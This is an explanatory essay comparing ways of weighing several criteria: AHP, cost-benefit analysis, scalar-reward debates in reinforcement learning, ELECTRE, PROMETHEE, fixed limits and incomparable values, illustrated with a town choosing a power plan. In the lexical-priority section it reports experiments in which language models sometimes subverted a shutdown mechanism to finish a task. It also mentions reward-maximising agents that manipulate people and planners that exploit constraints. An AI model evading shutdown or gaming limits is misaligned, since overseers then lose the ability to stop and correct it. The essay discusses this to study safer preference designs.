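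If all the judgements fitted together, each entry in the matrix M would be the ratio of two weights. Multiplying M by the list of weights w would then return the same list multiplied by n, the number of criteria. Real judgements seldom fit that well, so AHP takes the list that comes closest in a particular sense, the principal eigenvector. This is the w that satisfies

Mw = λw

for the largest possible λ. Here λ is about 4.15 and the weights are about 0.39, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.15. A reader can get almost the same weights by dividing each entry by its column's total and averaging across the rows.

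λ equals n when the judgements are perfectly consistent, and rises as they conflict more. The consistency index, (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1), is about 0.05 here. Dividing it by 0.90, the average index for random matrices of this size, gives a *consistency ratio* of about 0.06. By convention, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable.

So the matrix passes, and with these weights plan C wins with about 67 points, against 63 for B and 62 for A. If the panel had judged wetland and cost equally important, the matrix would have been perfectly consistent, with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and B would have won. One judgement that doesn't fit the others can therefore change the decision and still pass the test, because a low ratio means only that the judgements are roughly consistent.

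People often fail even this lenient test. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, collected human judgements to compare with those of language models. After training under an expert in multi-criteria methods, ten pairs of law students each worked on two sets of legal questions. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of the 20 resulting sets because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. Supporters of a single scale can take this as a reason to check people's judgements. It could also mean that many people have no stable exchange rates for the method to uncover.

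Another weakness of AHP is that a panel can call outages "twice as important" as wetland without saying how many hours or hectares it has in mind. The analyst can fix this by asking the panel to compare swings, which are specified changes in hours and hectares.

### Prices from what people would pay

Swing weighting and AHP rely on the participants' judgments. *Cost-benefit analysis* instead estimates what everyone affected by a decision would pay for each gain or to avoid each loss, and uses those amounts as its exchange rates. Some goods have market prices. For others, analysts look at related behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near a wetland, or ask people in surveys. A plan passes if its total gains exceed its total losses, so that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, though the test doesn't require them to do so.

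A single scale is attractive because it helps a government decide consistently across many cases. It can use the same price for an hour of outage in every town, for example. British guidance reserves the final comparison of public spending options for this kind of economic analysis. *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* calls that stance "wise but cautious".

A serious objection is that how much people would pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose the town has two districts of equal size. Households in one earn €20,000 a year and would each pay €50 to avoid eight hours of outages, while households in the other earn €80,000 and would each pay €200. If the town can spare only one district, the benefit of sparing the richer one counts four times as much in a cost-benefit analysis, although the outages may be just as unpleasant in both.

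Economists can reply with *distributional weights*, which count a euro as worth more when it goes to someone poorer. One simple rule multiplies each household's figure by average income divided by the household's own income. Average income here is €50,000, so the poorer household's €50 and the richer household's €200 both become €125, and the two districts count equally.

This removes the bias in the example, but the prices now depend on the assumption that a euro is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A different assumption would give different weights, and market data alone can't justify choosing one over another. The adjustment also does nothing for those who cannot pay at all, such as future residents and the herons in the wetland.

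### Why a weighted sum can miss the balanced option

Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two criteria. Many people would choose (4, 4), the only option without a zero, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights are w and 1 − w, (4, 4) gets 4, while the other two get 10w and 10(1 − w), and the larger of those is always at least 5. An option scoring (6, 6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two options, and a weighted sum can't select anything below that line. More generally, as *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes, linear weighting cannot recover solutions in the non-convex parts of a Pareto frontier.

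The town's table doesn't have this problem, since A, B and C can each win under some weights, but it might have arisen earlier. If the AI planner searched thousands of designs with a weighted sum and reported only the winners, it would never have proposed a plan like (4, 4), whatever weights it tried.

The standard reply is to use a non-linear function, and Akay and colleagues think this solves the problem. Taking the square root of each score before adding gives the balanced option 2 + 2 = 4 and each of the others about 3.2. Multiplying the two scores instead gives the balanced option 16 and each of the others 0.

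These repairs express different preferences. Taking square roots keeps the additive model and changes only the value functions. It suits someone for whom going from 0 to 4 matters more than going from 4 to 10. For that person, the mistake was in the original scores, not in adding them. Multiplication also fits the additive model as long as every score is above zero, because ranking options by the product of their scores gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. Preferential independence fails only where a score is zero, since the option then gets 0 overall however well it does on the other criterion. Multiplication therefore suits someone who thinks no gain can make up for a complete failure.

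Repetition can also remove the problem. A system that faced the same choice a thousand times could alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and average (5, 5), which beats (4, 4). The town can't do this because it will build its power supply only once.

### One reward for every goal

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a single number, called a *scalar reward*, at each step and learns by trial and error to make the total as large as possible. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that maximising the expected total of such a number can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes, which would mean that every goal fits on a single scale.

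*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It also holds that a scalar reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play the board game Go with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the end of the game. It learned to balance territory against influence because both contribute to winning.

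AlphaZero could discover that exchange rate because both goods were means to an end that someone could score. But the town's wetland and hours of power don't both serve some further result that the AI planner could measure, so practice would not reveal how much of one is worth how much of the other. People would have to specify that exchange rate in the reward.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent systems should have a separate reward for each objective. They point out that linear weights can't reach some balanced solutions, and that no scalar can represent a *lexicographic* ordering, in which the smallest gain on the top objective outranks any gain on the next. They add that a scalar is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for several rewards are more general. They also argue from biology that the brain may have something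 like a common currency, but the exchange rate between that currency and food or water changes with hunger and thirst.

Their other concern is safety. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, persuade people and set up a corporation to collect more. To Vamplew and colleagues, this resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips.

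The lexicographic argument is correct when results can vary continuously, but for a finite list of plans a single number can reproduce any complete and consistent ranking. A single scale can also allow for an exchange rate that changes with hunger. The pebble collector is dangerous because its reward leaves out almost everything people care about, and a list of rewards with the same omissions would be no safer.

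Vamplew and colleagues also expect their own agent to use a utility function, or something like it, to choose between courses of action. The dispute is therefore partly about when to combine the objectives. If a system learns about each objective separately, people can see the trade-offs and change them without retraining it from scratch. Someone who wants the exchange rates between objectives in the open should welcome that. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a later suggestion by Silver and Sutton for a reward that users can adjust, though its output is still a single number.

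Several theorems have since made the dispute more precise, many of them about *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review a 2021 result that such rewards cannot express every division of policies (rules for acting) into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, suppose a robot passes two junctions and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. For left-right to beat left-left, turning right at the second junction must earn more than turning left. For right-left to beat right-right, it must earn less, and no Markov reward can do both. The value of the second turn depends on the first, a failure of independence much like the one that defeats an additive model.

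Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a linear weighting of them. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore can't reproduce rankings that use lexicographic priorities, minimum thresholds or each policy's result on its worst objective.

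Their result limits the reply about balanced options. The town can apply a non-linear function to finished plans, but an AI system that learns step by step may not be able to learn the same preference from a Markov reward. If the system can add one unit to either objective at each step and should choose whichever is behind, it needs the running totals.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. Designing a reward is much easier if only the best policy matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), note that a designer can give +1 for each action the desired policy would take and −1 for any other. But the designer has to know the right policy before training starts.

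The fullest answer comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They prove that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences, including preferences between gambles, if and only if those preferences meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
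- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

The robot at the junctions violates only the last of these. When the other four hold, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history, because the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the value of everything so far. Bowling and colleagues warn that a system with limited memory may be unable to compute this reward.

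Completeness requires that any two options can be compared, so *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can only encode goals that involve no incomparable options. Transitivity can fail when a reward has to represent a group. If three equal groups of residents rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this pattern to show that pooled preferences may fit no scalar reward, since A can't score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A all at once.

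Independence conflicts with some kinds of limit. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, which can be restated using the town's figures. Suppose the town wants the cheapest plan that keeps expected outages in the worst-served district to at most 10 hours. It prefers C, with 6 hours, to A, with 12, although C costs €10m more. Now suppose a coin toss will decide between the chosen plan and plan B, which has 4 hours of outages and costs €24m. A toss between C and B averages 5 hours and €28m. A toss between A and B averages 8 hours and €23m, which is within the limit and cheaper, so the town now prefers the toss that includes A.

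A supporter of a single scale would call this irrational, because the chance of getting B is the same in both tosses and shouldn't affect the choice between A and C. Someone who favours limits could answer that the town's mistake was applying the limit to an average. If the town instead rejected any gamble that might leave a district without power for more than 10 hours, it would prefer the toss with C to the toss with A, just as it prefers C to A. But that rule violates continuity. The town prefers B to C because B is cheaper, yet it would refuse to swap C for a gamble almost certain to give it B if there was any chance of getting A.

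## The case for limiting how far one gain can offset another loss

With equal weights, a hectare of wetland is worth €0.4m a year to the town. A plan that destroyed all 50 hectares would beat an otherwise identical plan that spared them if it saved more than €20m a year. Someone who accepts every step of the additive model may still object to this result, because it implies that a large enough saving can make up for any loss.

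Analysts have two main ways to limit how far a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. In *outranking*, they compare options in pairs and do not count one as at least as good as another if it is much worse on an important criterion. They can also set fixed limits, remove every option that crosses one, whatever the alternatives are, and weigh up the rest.

### Why Roy's group gave up the weighted sum

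Outranking began in 1965, when analysts at the European consultancy SEMA were using a weighted sum to help firms choose new activities. According to *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2005), the company's engineers noticed "serious drawbacks" in this approach and consulted Bernard Roy, who devised the first ELECTRE method that year. The name abbreviates a French phrase meaning "elimination and choice expressing reality".

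A later survey with the same main title, by Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), gives an example of what can go wrong. On four criteria scored from 0 to 10, one option gets 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and another gets 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. With equal weights, the first option wins with an average of 8.125 to 8.1, because three leads of at most 1.2 points offset a deficit of 3.1 on the last criterion. The result is also fragile, since raising the second option's third score from 7.3 to 7.5 reverses it.

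A supporter of a single scale can use the same fix here as for the balanced option. Taking the square root of each score before adding puts the second option ahead, 11.38 to 11.33, so the example isn't an argument against totals in general.

Roy's group also avoided totals because they require information people may not have. In *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, Roy (1991) observes that the decision-maker is often hard to identify or reach, and that even one who can be reached has rarely put numbers on how important each criterion is. The town's residents might be unable to say whether a hectare is worth €0.4m or €0.9m a year, yet agree that 40 hectares is too much to lose for what plan B offers over plan C. Outranking is designed to work with such judgements.

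### How ELECTRE works

One option *outranks* another if there are enough reasons to call it at least as good and no strong reason against doing so. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, sets out the rule used in ELECTRE I, the oldest version. For each pair of options, the analyst adds up the weights of the criteria on which the first does at least as well as the second. The total is the *concordance index*:

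c(a, b) = sum of the weights of all criteria on which a is at least as good as b

Option a can outrank b only if this index reaches a chosen threshold. Roy says that thresholds between 3/5 and 4/5 seem natural in practice. The analyst then checks for *discordance* by looking at the criteria on which a is worse. If the gap on any of them exceeds that criterion's *veto* threshold, a does not outrank b, however much weight the other criteria carry.

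Suppose the town uses equal weights and a concordance threshold of 0.7. It also sets a veto at 35 hectares, so that no plan can outrank another if it destroys over 35 hectares more. The other criteria have no veto. Each row of this table gives one plan's concordance index against the others:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **B** | 0.5 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
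| **C** | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | 0.75 |
| **D** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |

A and B each win on half the weight, so neither outranks the other, and the same is true of A and C. B does better than C on outages, cover and cost, which gives it 0.75 of the weight and would normally be enough. But B destroys 40 hectares more than C, so the veto applies. A, B and C all outrank D. (B destroys 30 hectares more than D, which is within the limit.)

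To get a shortlist, the analyst looks for the smallest set of options in which no member outranks another and every option outside the set is outranked by at least one member. Here that set is A, B and C, the same three plans that were left after the check for dominance, so choosing weights and two thresholds has brought the town no closer to a decision. This result may accurately reflect a close choice, but a council that has to sign a contract will need a further way to choose among the three plans.

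The veto in this example only prevents B, the plan that destroys the most wetland, from eliminating C. It doesn't remove B itself. Without the veto, B would outrank C and the shortlist would be A and B.

The weights also mean something different from those in a weighted total. Bouyssou compares them to numbers of votes, with the concordance threshold as the majority required. They are not exchange rates, and they don't depend on the range of results. IPBES's *Outranking*, a guide from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, notes that people assign them by perceived importance without considering how widely the options' results vary. This makes the weights easier to give, since residents can say that outages matter more than cost without working out how many euros avoiding an hour of outage is worth.

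The drawback is that the size of a win does not count. B beats C on cost by €8m a year, but it would get the same 0.25 of the weight if it won by one euro. Later versions of ELECTRE partly correct this with an *indifference threshold*, a gap too small to matter, and a *preference threshold*, a gap large enough to count in full. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy also say that these methods suit problems with more than five criteria, and the town has only four. With so few, one criterion can carry a large share of the weight.

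Option A can beat B on most criteria, B can beat C on most, and C can still beat A on most. Majority votes among residents can produce the same kind of cycle. ELECTRE I treats all the options in such a cycle as equally good, which Figueira, Mousseau and Roy concede is open to criticism.

### How PROMETHEE works

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans presented in 1982, also compares options in pairs but takes some account of the size of each gap. In *How to select and how to rank projects*, Brans, Vincke and Mareschal (1986) first choose a *preference function* for each criterion, which turns one option's lead over another into a number from 0 (no preference) to 1 (full preference). They offer six shapes for this function. In the simplest, any lead counts as 1. In others, small leads count as 0 or the preference rises gradually with the lead.

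Suppose the town uses a straight line that reaches 1 at a lead of 40 points on any criterion. That is 8 hours of outages, 20 hectares, 20 percentage points of cover or €8m a year. B leads A by 8 hours, which counts as 1, and by 15 percentage points, which counts as 0.75. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives B's *preference index* over A:

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.4375

A leads B by 35 hectares, which counts as 1, and by €2m, which counts as 0.25, so its index over B is 0.3125. The analyst calculates these indices for every pair of plans. A plan's *leaving flow* is the sum of its indices over the other plans, and its *entering flow* is the sum of the other plans' indices over it. Its *net flow* is the leaving flow minus the entering flow.

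| Plan | Leaving flow | Entering flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.6250 |
| B | 1.5625 | 0.8125 | 0.7500 |
| C | 1.1250 | 1.0625 | 0.0625 |
| D | 0.4375 | 1.8750 | −1.4375 |

In PROMETHEE I, one plan ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both flows and better on at least one. A and B both rank above C, and C ranks above D. But B has the higher leaving flow and A has the lower entering flow, so the method does not rank A and B against each other. PROMETHEE II uses only the net flow and puts B first. In *PROMETHEE Methods*, Brans and Mareschal recommend looking at both rankings, because the complete ranking from PROMETHEE II is easier to use but loses information.

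B comes first, even though A had the highest weighted total with the same weights, because the preference function used here treats all leads above 20 hectares the same. The 35 extra hectares that B destroys count as if they were 20. This makes a large loss count for less than it would in a weighted total, whereas a veto would make it decisive. Someone who wanted to protect the wetland could therefore do worse with PROMETHEE than with a weighted total.

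Mareschal (2015) shows in *Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation* that PROMETHEE II gives the same ranking as a weighted sum if every preference function rises in a straight line to 1 at the same threshold and no gap between options exceeds that threshold. If the town raised the threshold from 40 points to 100, A would be first again.

In their example, Brans and colleagues compare six hydroelectric projects on six equally weighted criteria, one of which is the number of villages to evacuate. One project would produce 90 megawatts and empty eight villages, and another would produce 58 megawatts and empty one. PROMETHEE I does not rank these two against each other. The preference function for villages depends only on which project empties fewer, so emptying eight villages instead of one counts no more heavily than emptying four instead of three. Anyone who thinks the villagers have a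 right to stay will find it strange to give their removal only a sixth of the total weight.

### Fixed limits

A fixed limit applies to each plan's own results, whatever the other plans offer. If the town decides to lose no more than 30 hectares of wetland, that rules out B, which would lose 45. Of the remaining plans, A still dominates D, so the choice is between A and C.

One argument for such limits comes from a debate about what each generation owes the next. Supporters of *weak sustainability* hold that manufactured capital, such as roads and power stations, can replace natural capital, so a society may run down its wetlands if it builds enough of value in their place. Supporters of *strong sustainability* hold that some natural capital is replaceable only to a very limited extent, or not at all. A weighted total fits the weak view because it allows a gain on one criterion to make up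 for any loss on another, at a rate set by the weights.

The town can calculate what it gives up by setting a limit. If outages are weighted twice as heavily as each of the other criteria, B has the highest total, but the limit rules it out. The town then loses B's four-point lead over C, which is worth €4m a year at the exchange rates those weights imply. With equal weights the town gives up nothing, because A has the highest total even without the limit.

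In *Strong Sustainability Paradigm in TOPSIS Method*, Karczmarczyk, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) adjust the results on each criterion before ranking the options. TOPSIS ranks options by how close they are to an imaginary option with the best result on every criterion, and how far they are from one with the worst. The researchers first pull above-average results back towards the average, so that an option can't win through a few outstanding strengths. They tested this on seven wind farms planned for the Baltic Sea, using 30 equally weighted criteria. Baltica 2, a very large project, ranked first without the adjustment, second when they removed half of each lead over the average, and fifth when they removed all of it.

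The adjustment clearly reduces compensation, but any protection it gives nature is incidental. It lowers an outstanding result on carbon savings just as it lowers one on power output, and it does not stop a wind farm from destroying a habitat. Many of the 30 criteria also grow with the size of the project, including its capacity, yearly output, households supplied and tonnes of coal saved, so Baltica 2's original lead may owe as much to double counting as to compensation.

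Excluding every plan that involves eviction would also be a fixed limit. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning that they restrict what someone may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than making respect for rights one of the goals. Suppose the town could evict one family to build a flood barrier that would save two other families' homes. It would build the barrier if its goal were for as few families as possible to lose their homes, but not if it treated the right against eviction as a constraint. The constraint applies to the town's own act of evicting someone, even when that act would prevent greater losses.

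*Lexical priority*, or lexicographic ordering, is stricter than a limit or a veto because lower criteria can only break ties. If wetland came first, the town would choose C, which destroys 5 hectares, even if A destroyed 5.1 hectares and supplied free electricity without outages. Hardly anyone would give up free, reliable electricity to save a tenth of a hectare.

Lexical priority is more plausible when the most important criterion has only two possible results. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply it to an AI system that should shut down when someone tells it to. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If a system adds the value of obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough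 task can justify disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no task can justify evading it. They also make the preference for shutting down depend on what the person says, since a system that always preferred to be off would be useless.

Engineers who train AI systems more often use *constrained optimisation*, in which the system maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit:

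maximise reward, subject to harm ≤ limit

A common way to train such a system is to maximise reward − λ × (harm − limit), where λ is the penalty for each unit of harm. Training raises λ while harm exceeds the limit and lowers it while harm is below the limit. Because λ is an exchange rate between harm and reward, this method is much like a weighted sum, except that people choose the limit and training finds the rate.

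For a single decision, a limit and a price can lead to the same choice. With the weights that put B ahead of C by 68 to 64, a hectare is worth €0.4m a year. Raising that to just over €0.5m would put C first, as the 30-hectare limit does. But the limit and the price can lead to different choices when the facts change. If the builders of B cut its yearly cost by €4m, B would rank first again at the new price but would still break the limit.

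Constraints in machine learning also have two weaknesses. Engineers often apply the limit to the average over many runs, so a system can satisfy it and still far exceed it in some runs. A constraint also doesn't reward the system for doing better than the limit, as with the emissions ceiling in Lee and colleagues' study. A planner told to find the cheapest design that destroys no more than 30 hectares of wetland might well choose one that destroys 29.9. The town can prevent this by giving wetland a weight as well as a limit.

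### A framework that excludes options before weighing them

*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) proposes combining limits with a weighted sum in AI ethics. Axiology is the philosophical study of values, and the framework sorts values into three kinds. *Intrinsic* values, such as dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy, deserve respect for their own sake. *Instrumental* values, such as accuracy and efficiency, matter for what they help people achieve. *Relational* values, such as trust and accountability, arise between people, institutions and AI systems.

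Under the framework, people first exclude or reconsider any option that violates a minimum standard for an intrinsic value. They then score the remaining options and add up the weighted scores, with every intrinsic criterion required to have a weight above zero. Finally, they test how much the ranking depends on the weights and discuss the result. The paper recommends a weighted sum because participants can follow it more easily than outranking.

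Its main example is a hypothetical choice between two diagnostic systems for a health service. System A draws on extensive patient data, so it is more accurate but puts privacy at greater risk, and it works less evenly across demographic groups. System B uses less data. Their scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, are:

| | Accuracy | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| System B | 3 | 4 | 4 |

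If accuracy has weight w, privacy and fairness share the remaining 1 − w. System A's total is 4w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 2w, and System B's is 3w + 4(1 − w), or 4 − w, so A wins only if w is greater than two-thirds. With the paper's illustrative weights for five clinical settings, B wins in four, and A wins only in emergency medicine, by 3.4 to 3.3.

Knowing the tipping point is useful because it shows that a hospital that prefers System A has to defend giving accuracy more than twice as much weight as privacy and fairness together. But requiring a weight above zero for intrinsic values does not protect them. A hospital could follow that rule by giving privacy and fairness a weight of 0.001 each and accuracy 0.998, and System A would win by about 4 to 3.

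Only the exclusion step can provide real protection, and the example doesn't include one. A minimum privacy score of 3 would exclude System A in every setting, including emergency medicine, whatever the weights, while a minimum of 2 would let both systems pass, so the choice of minimum could decide the outcome. The paper does set a limit for criminal justice, arguing that no gain in efficiency can justify a system that systematically disadvantages particular groups. Applied to medicine, that principle might exclude System A before any weighing, because the system performs unevenly across groups.

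The framework also recommends ordinal scores, for example from 1 to 5, to record qualitative judgements, but these give only an order, which is not enough for an additive model. Suppose the experts who gave System B a 3 for accuracy meant only that it was worse than a 4 and better than a 2. A score of 3.5 would then express their judgement equally well, but it would raise the tipping point from 0.67 to 0.8, and System A would lose in emergency medicine by 3.4 to 3.65. Any other score between 2 and 4 would fit their judgement too, so the tipping point could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

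The paper acknowledges the danger of false precision and suggests that outranking may be more suitable when values have no common measure. Outranking would reduce false precision in the scores, because a concordance index uses only their order. Someone would still have to say which gaps are large enough for a veto, but they could do so in words rather than numbers.

### Objections to limits

A veto or fixed limit may be an unexplained trade-off. The town's veto at 35 hectares keeps C on the shortlist, but a veto at 40 would remove it because B would then outrank C. Whoever sets the number is deciding how much wetland is worth giving up for B's benefits, even though limits were supposed to avoid that question.

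Bouyssou's method for setting a veto relies on residents making trade-offs. The analyst describes two imaginary plans. The first has one of the worst possible results for wetland and the second has one of the best, but the first is better on every other criterion. If the residents still consider the first plan at least as good, wetland needs no veto. Otherwise, the analyst narrows the gap in wetland results until they do, and sets the veto threshold slightly above that gap.

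Defenders of outranking mostly accept this. According to Figueira and colleagues, the analyst and the decision-maker construct weights and vetoes together, and there is no "true value" to discover. Roy recommends trying a range of values and keeping only the conclusions that hold across that range. Brans and colleagues did something similar with 21 problems, changing the thresholds at random within a range of 20%. The average correlation between the new rankings and the original ones was 0.98 for PROMETHEE and 0.94 to 0.95 for ELECTRE III. These figures suggest that rankings as a whole are stable, but the correlation could be that high even if the top two options had changed places, which matters here because the town will build only one plan.

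Even limits based on ecology depend partly on human choices. A marsh may stop supporting its birds below a certain size, but people have to decide which birds to keep and how much risk of losing them to accept. *A strong sustainability approach to development trajectories* (2022) treats the "good condition" that a society aims for as a social construct. Limits are useful in practice because people can often agree that a loss is too large without agreeing on a price for every hectare.

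Fixed limits also make tiny breaches count as much as huge ones. A plan that destroyed 30.1 hectares would be out, however good it was otherwise, and so would one that destroyed 300. Roy's answer is to let opposition grow gradually, as ELECTRE III does. Between the preference threshold and the veto threshold, the *discordance index* rises in a straight line:

d = (gap − preference threshold) ÷ (veto threshold − preference threshold)

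If d is greater than the concordance index c, the *credibility* of the claim that one option outranks the other falls from c to c × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − c). With several such criteria, the analyst multiplies by a similar fraction for each. Suppose the town sets the preference threshold for wetland at 5 hectares and the veto at 45. B's concordance index against C is 0.75, and its 40 extra hectares give a d of (40 − 5) ÷ (45 − 5), or 0.875. Credibility falls to 0.75 × 0.125 ÷ 0.25, which is 0.375. With a gap of 35 hectares it would still be 0.75, and at 45 it would be 0.

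This replaces the sudden cutoff with a gradual one, though Roy admits he chose a straight line for simplicity. It also loses some of the appeal of a sudden cutoff, which is easy to check and hard to bargain over. That matters if developers or an AI planner will look for ways to get a little more. For rights, a gradual cutoff seems wrong altogether, since few people think a small eviction is nearly permissible.

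Several limits may be impossible to meet at once. Suppose the town also insists that no district should go without power for more than 5 hours a year. Only B meets that limit, and B breaks the one on wetland. The town must then look for a fifth plan or relax a limit, and to decide which limit to relax, it has to compare hours without power with hectares of wetland. The Axiology–MCDA paper raises the same problem for moral theories based on non-negotiable duties, which can conflict with each other. Duties not to do something are easier to reconcile, because the town can respect all of them by building nothing, but building nothing wouldn't fulfill a duty to provide a minimum supply of electricity.

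Absolute limits are hardest to defend when results are uncertain. Every power plan carries some risk of killing a worker or a passer-by, and building nothing risks a death in an outage. If the town may not take any chance of causing a death, it can't build anything. If it gives lexical priority to making that chance as small as possible, it must accept any increase in cost to reduce a risk of one in a million to one in two million, and the other criteria will almost never matter. Similarly, an AI system with an absolute duty to obey shutdown instructions might keep checking for them and never start its task if there was always some chance that it had missed one.

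The usual solution is to ignore risks below a certain level, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death from any one plan. This lets the town act, but small risks add up. Over a thousand independent decisions at that level, the chance of at least one death is about 10%. To prevent that, the town would also need to limit the total risk and divide the allowed amount among its plans by deciding which benefits justify a larger share.

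## The case that some options cannot be ranked

Plan A has the highest total with equal weights, plan B when outages count double, and plan C when outages and wetland both count for more than cover and cost. Some philosophers think there may be no right weights to find, although someone who believes in a single scale will look for them. On their view, a resident who knew every relevant fact and had thought hard about the plans could still conclude that none of the three is better than the others and that they aren't equally good.

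### Three claims that are easily confused

Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The mildest is that some values have no common unit of measurement. This idea fits naturally with value pluralism, the view associated with Isaiah Berlin that there are several basic values and no single value underlying them all. A pluralist could deny that €0.4m a year measures anything about a hectare of marsh.

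But two options can be easy to rank even when no single unit measures both. Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that no unit exists for comparing an apple pie with a lifetime's achievement, yet everyone can say which adds more to a life. Likewise, residents who refuse to put a price on wetland can agree that saving one more hectare isn't worth an extra €17m a year. Incommensurability therefore casts doubt on the precise exchange rates in an additive model, but it doesn't show that any particular pair of plans can't be ranked.

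Joseph Raz makes a stronger claim about the options themselves. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good either. Raz concludes that nobody can compare them.

Raz also thinks that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them. People offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month are typically indignant, and Raz holds that someone who compares companionship with money is incapable of real companionship. This differs from lexical priority because Raz does not rank companionship above money. In his view, someone who takes the money has chosen a different kind of life and isn't acting against reason. A resident might likewise refuse to compare money with a marsh where her family has fished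 for generations. The council still has to decide whether to build there, but Raz's view gives it no reason to choose either option.

Chang thinks such options are comparable, but *on a par*. In her view, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and their fields are too different for them to have been equally creative, yet people can sensibly compare them. *Hard Choices* explains parity as a difference that has a size but no direction. The difference has both when one option is better, and its size is zero when the two are equally good.

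Chang's argument for comparability works by small steps. In the town's case, it would start with a version of plan A that costs €40m a year and is clearly worse than B, then cut the cost by €1m at a time until it reached the actual €22m. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable options incomparable, so A must be comparable with B. But arguments of this form can lead to false conclusions. For example, removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, so the same reasoning would imply that a man with no hair isn't bald.

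The disagreement between Raz and Chang affects how a sensible person can choose. Raz thinks there is good reason to choose either option, so either choice is reasonable. Chang thinks reason cannot guide a choice between incomparable options, but a person can still make a reasoned choice between options on a par. She reserves the term *hard choice* for options on a par, whereas Wang applies it to any two unranked options.

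### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for unranked options asks what happens when one of them gets slightly better. Let A+ be plan A with its yearly cost cut from €22m to €21m. Applied to the town, the steps in *Hard Choices* are:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B as a power supply for the town.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B as well. So A and B are not equally good.
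5. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

Hardly anyone will dispute the second premise, since A+ dominates A. The fourth step assumes that equally good options can replace each other in any comparison, which also seems safe. The first and third premises are judgements about the case, and someone with settled exchange rates would reject at least one of them. With equal weights, for example, A is already better than B. The argument must also use one standard throughout, here "as a power supply for the town", because A is plainly better than B on cost alone.

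One reply is that the residents don't know which plan is better. Someone who can't tell which of two parcels is heavier may still be unable to tell after sticking a stamp on one of them, but one parcel may still be heavier. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges only which tastes better to them right now. Neither tastes better, and this remains true after whipped cream improves the pie. The taster is the authority on this question, so there is no hidden fact to discover.

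For bigger decisions, Chang asks only for practical certainty, meaning enough confidence to act. Someone on the way to work can be sure enough that the kitchen lights are off to keep going without checking. Chang thinks people can likewise be sure enough that neither of two careers is better. The dessert example makes it plausible that some options are unranked, but extending it to the town is riskier because no resident has the same authority over how much a wetland matters as over how a pie tastes. People who can't rank A and B may also just need to think longer.

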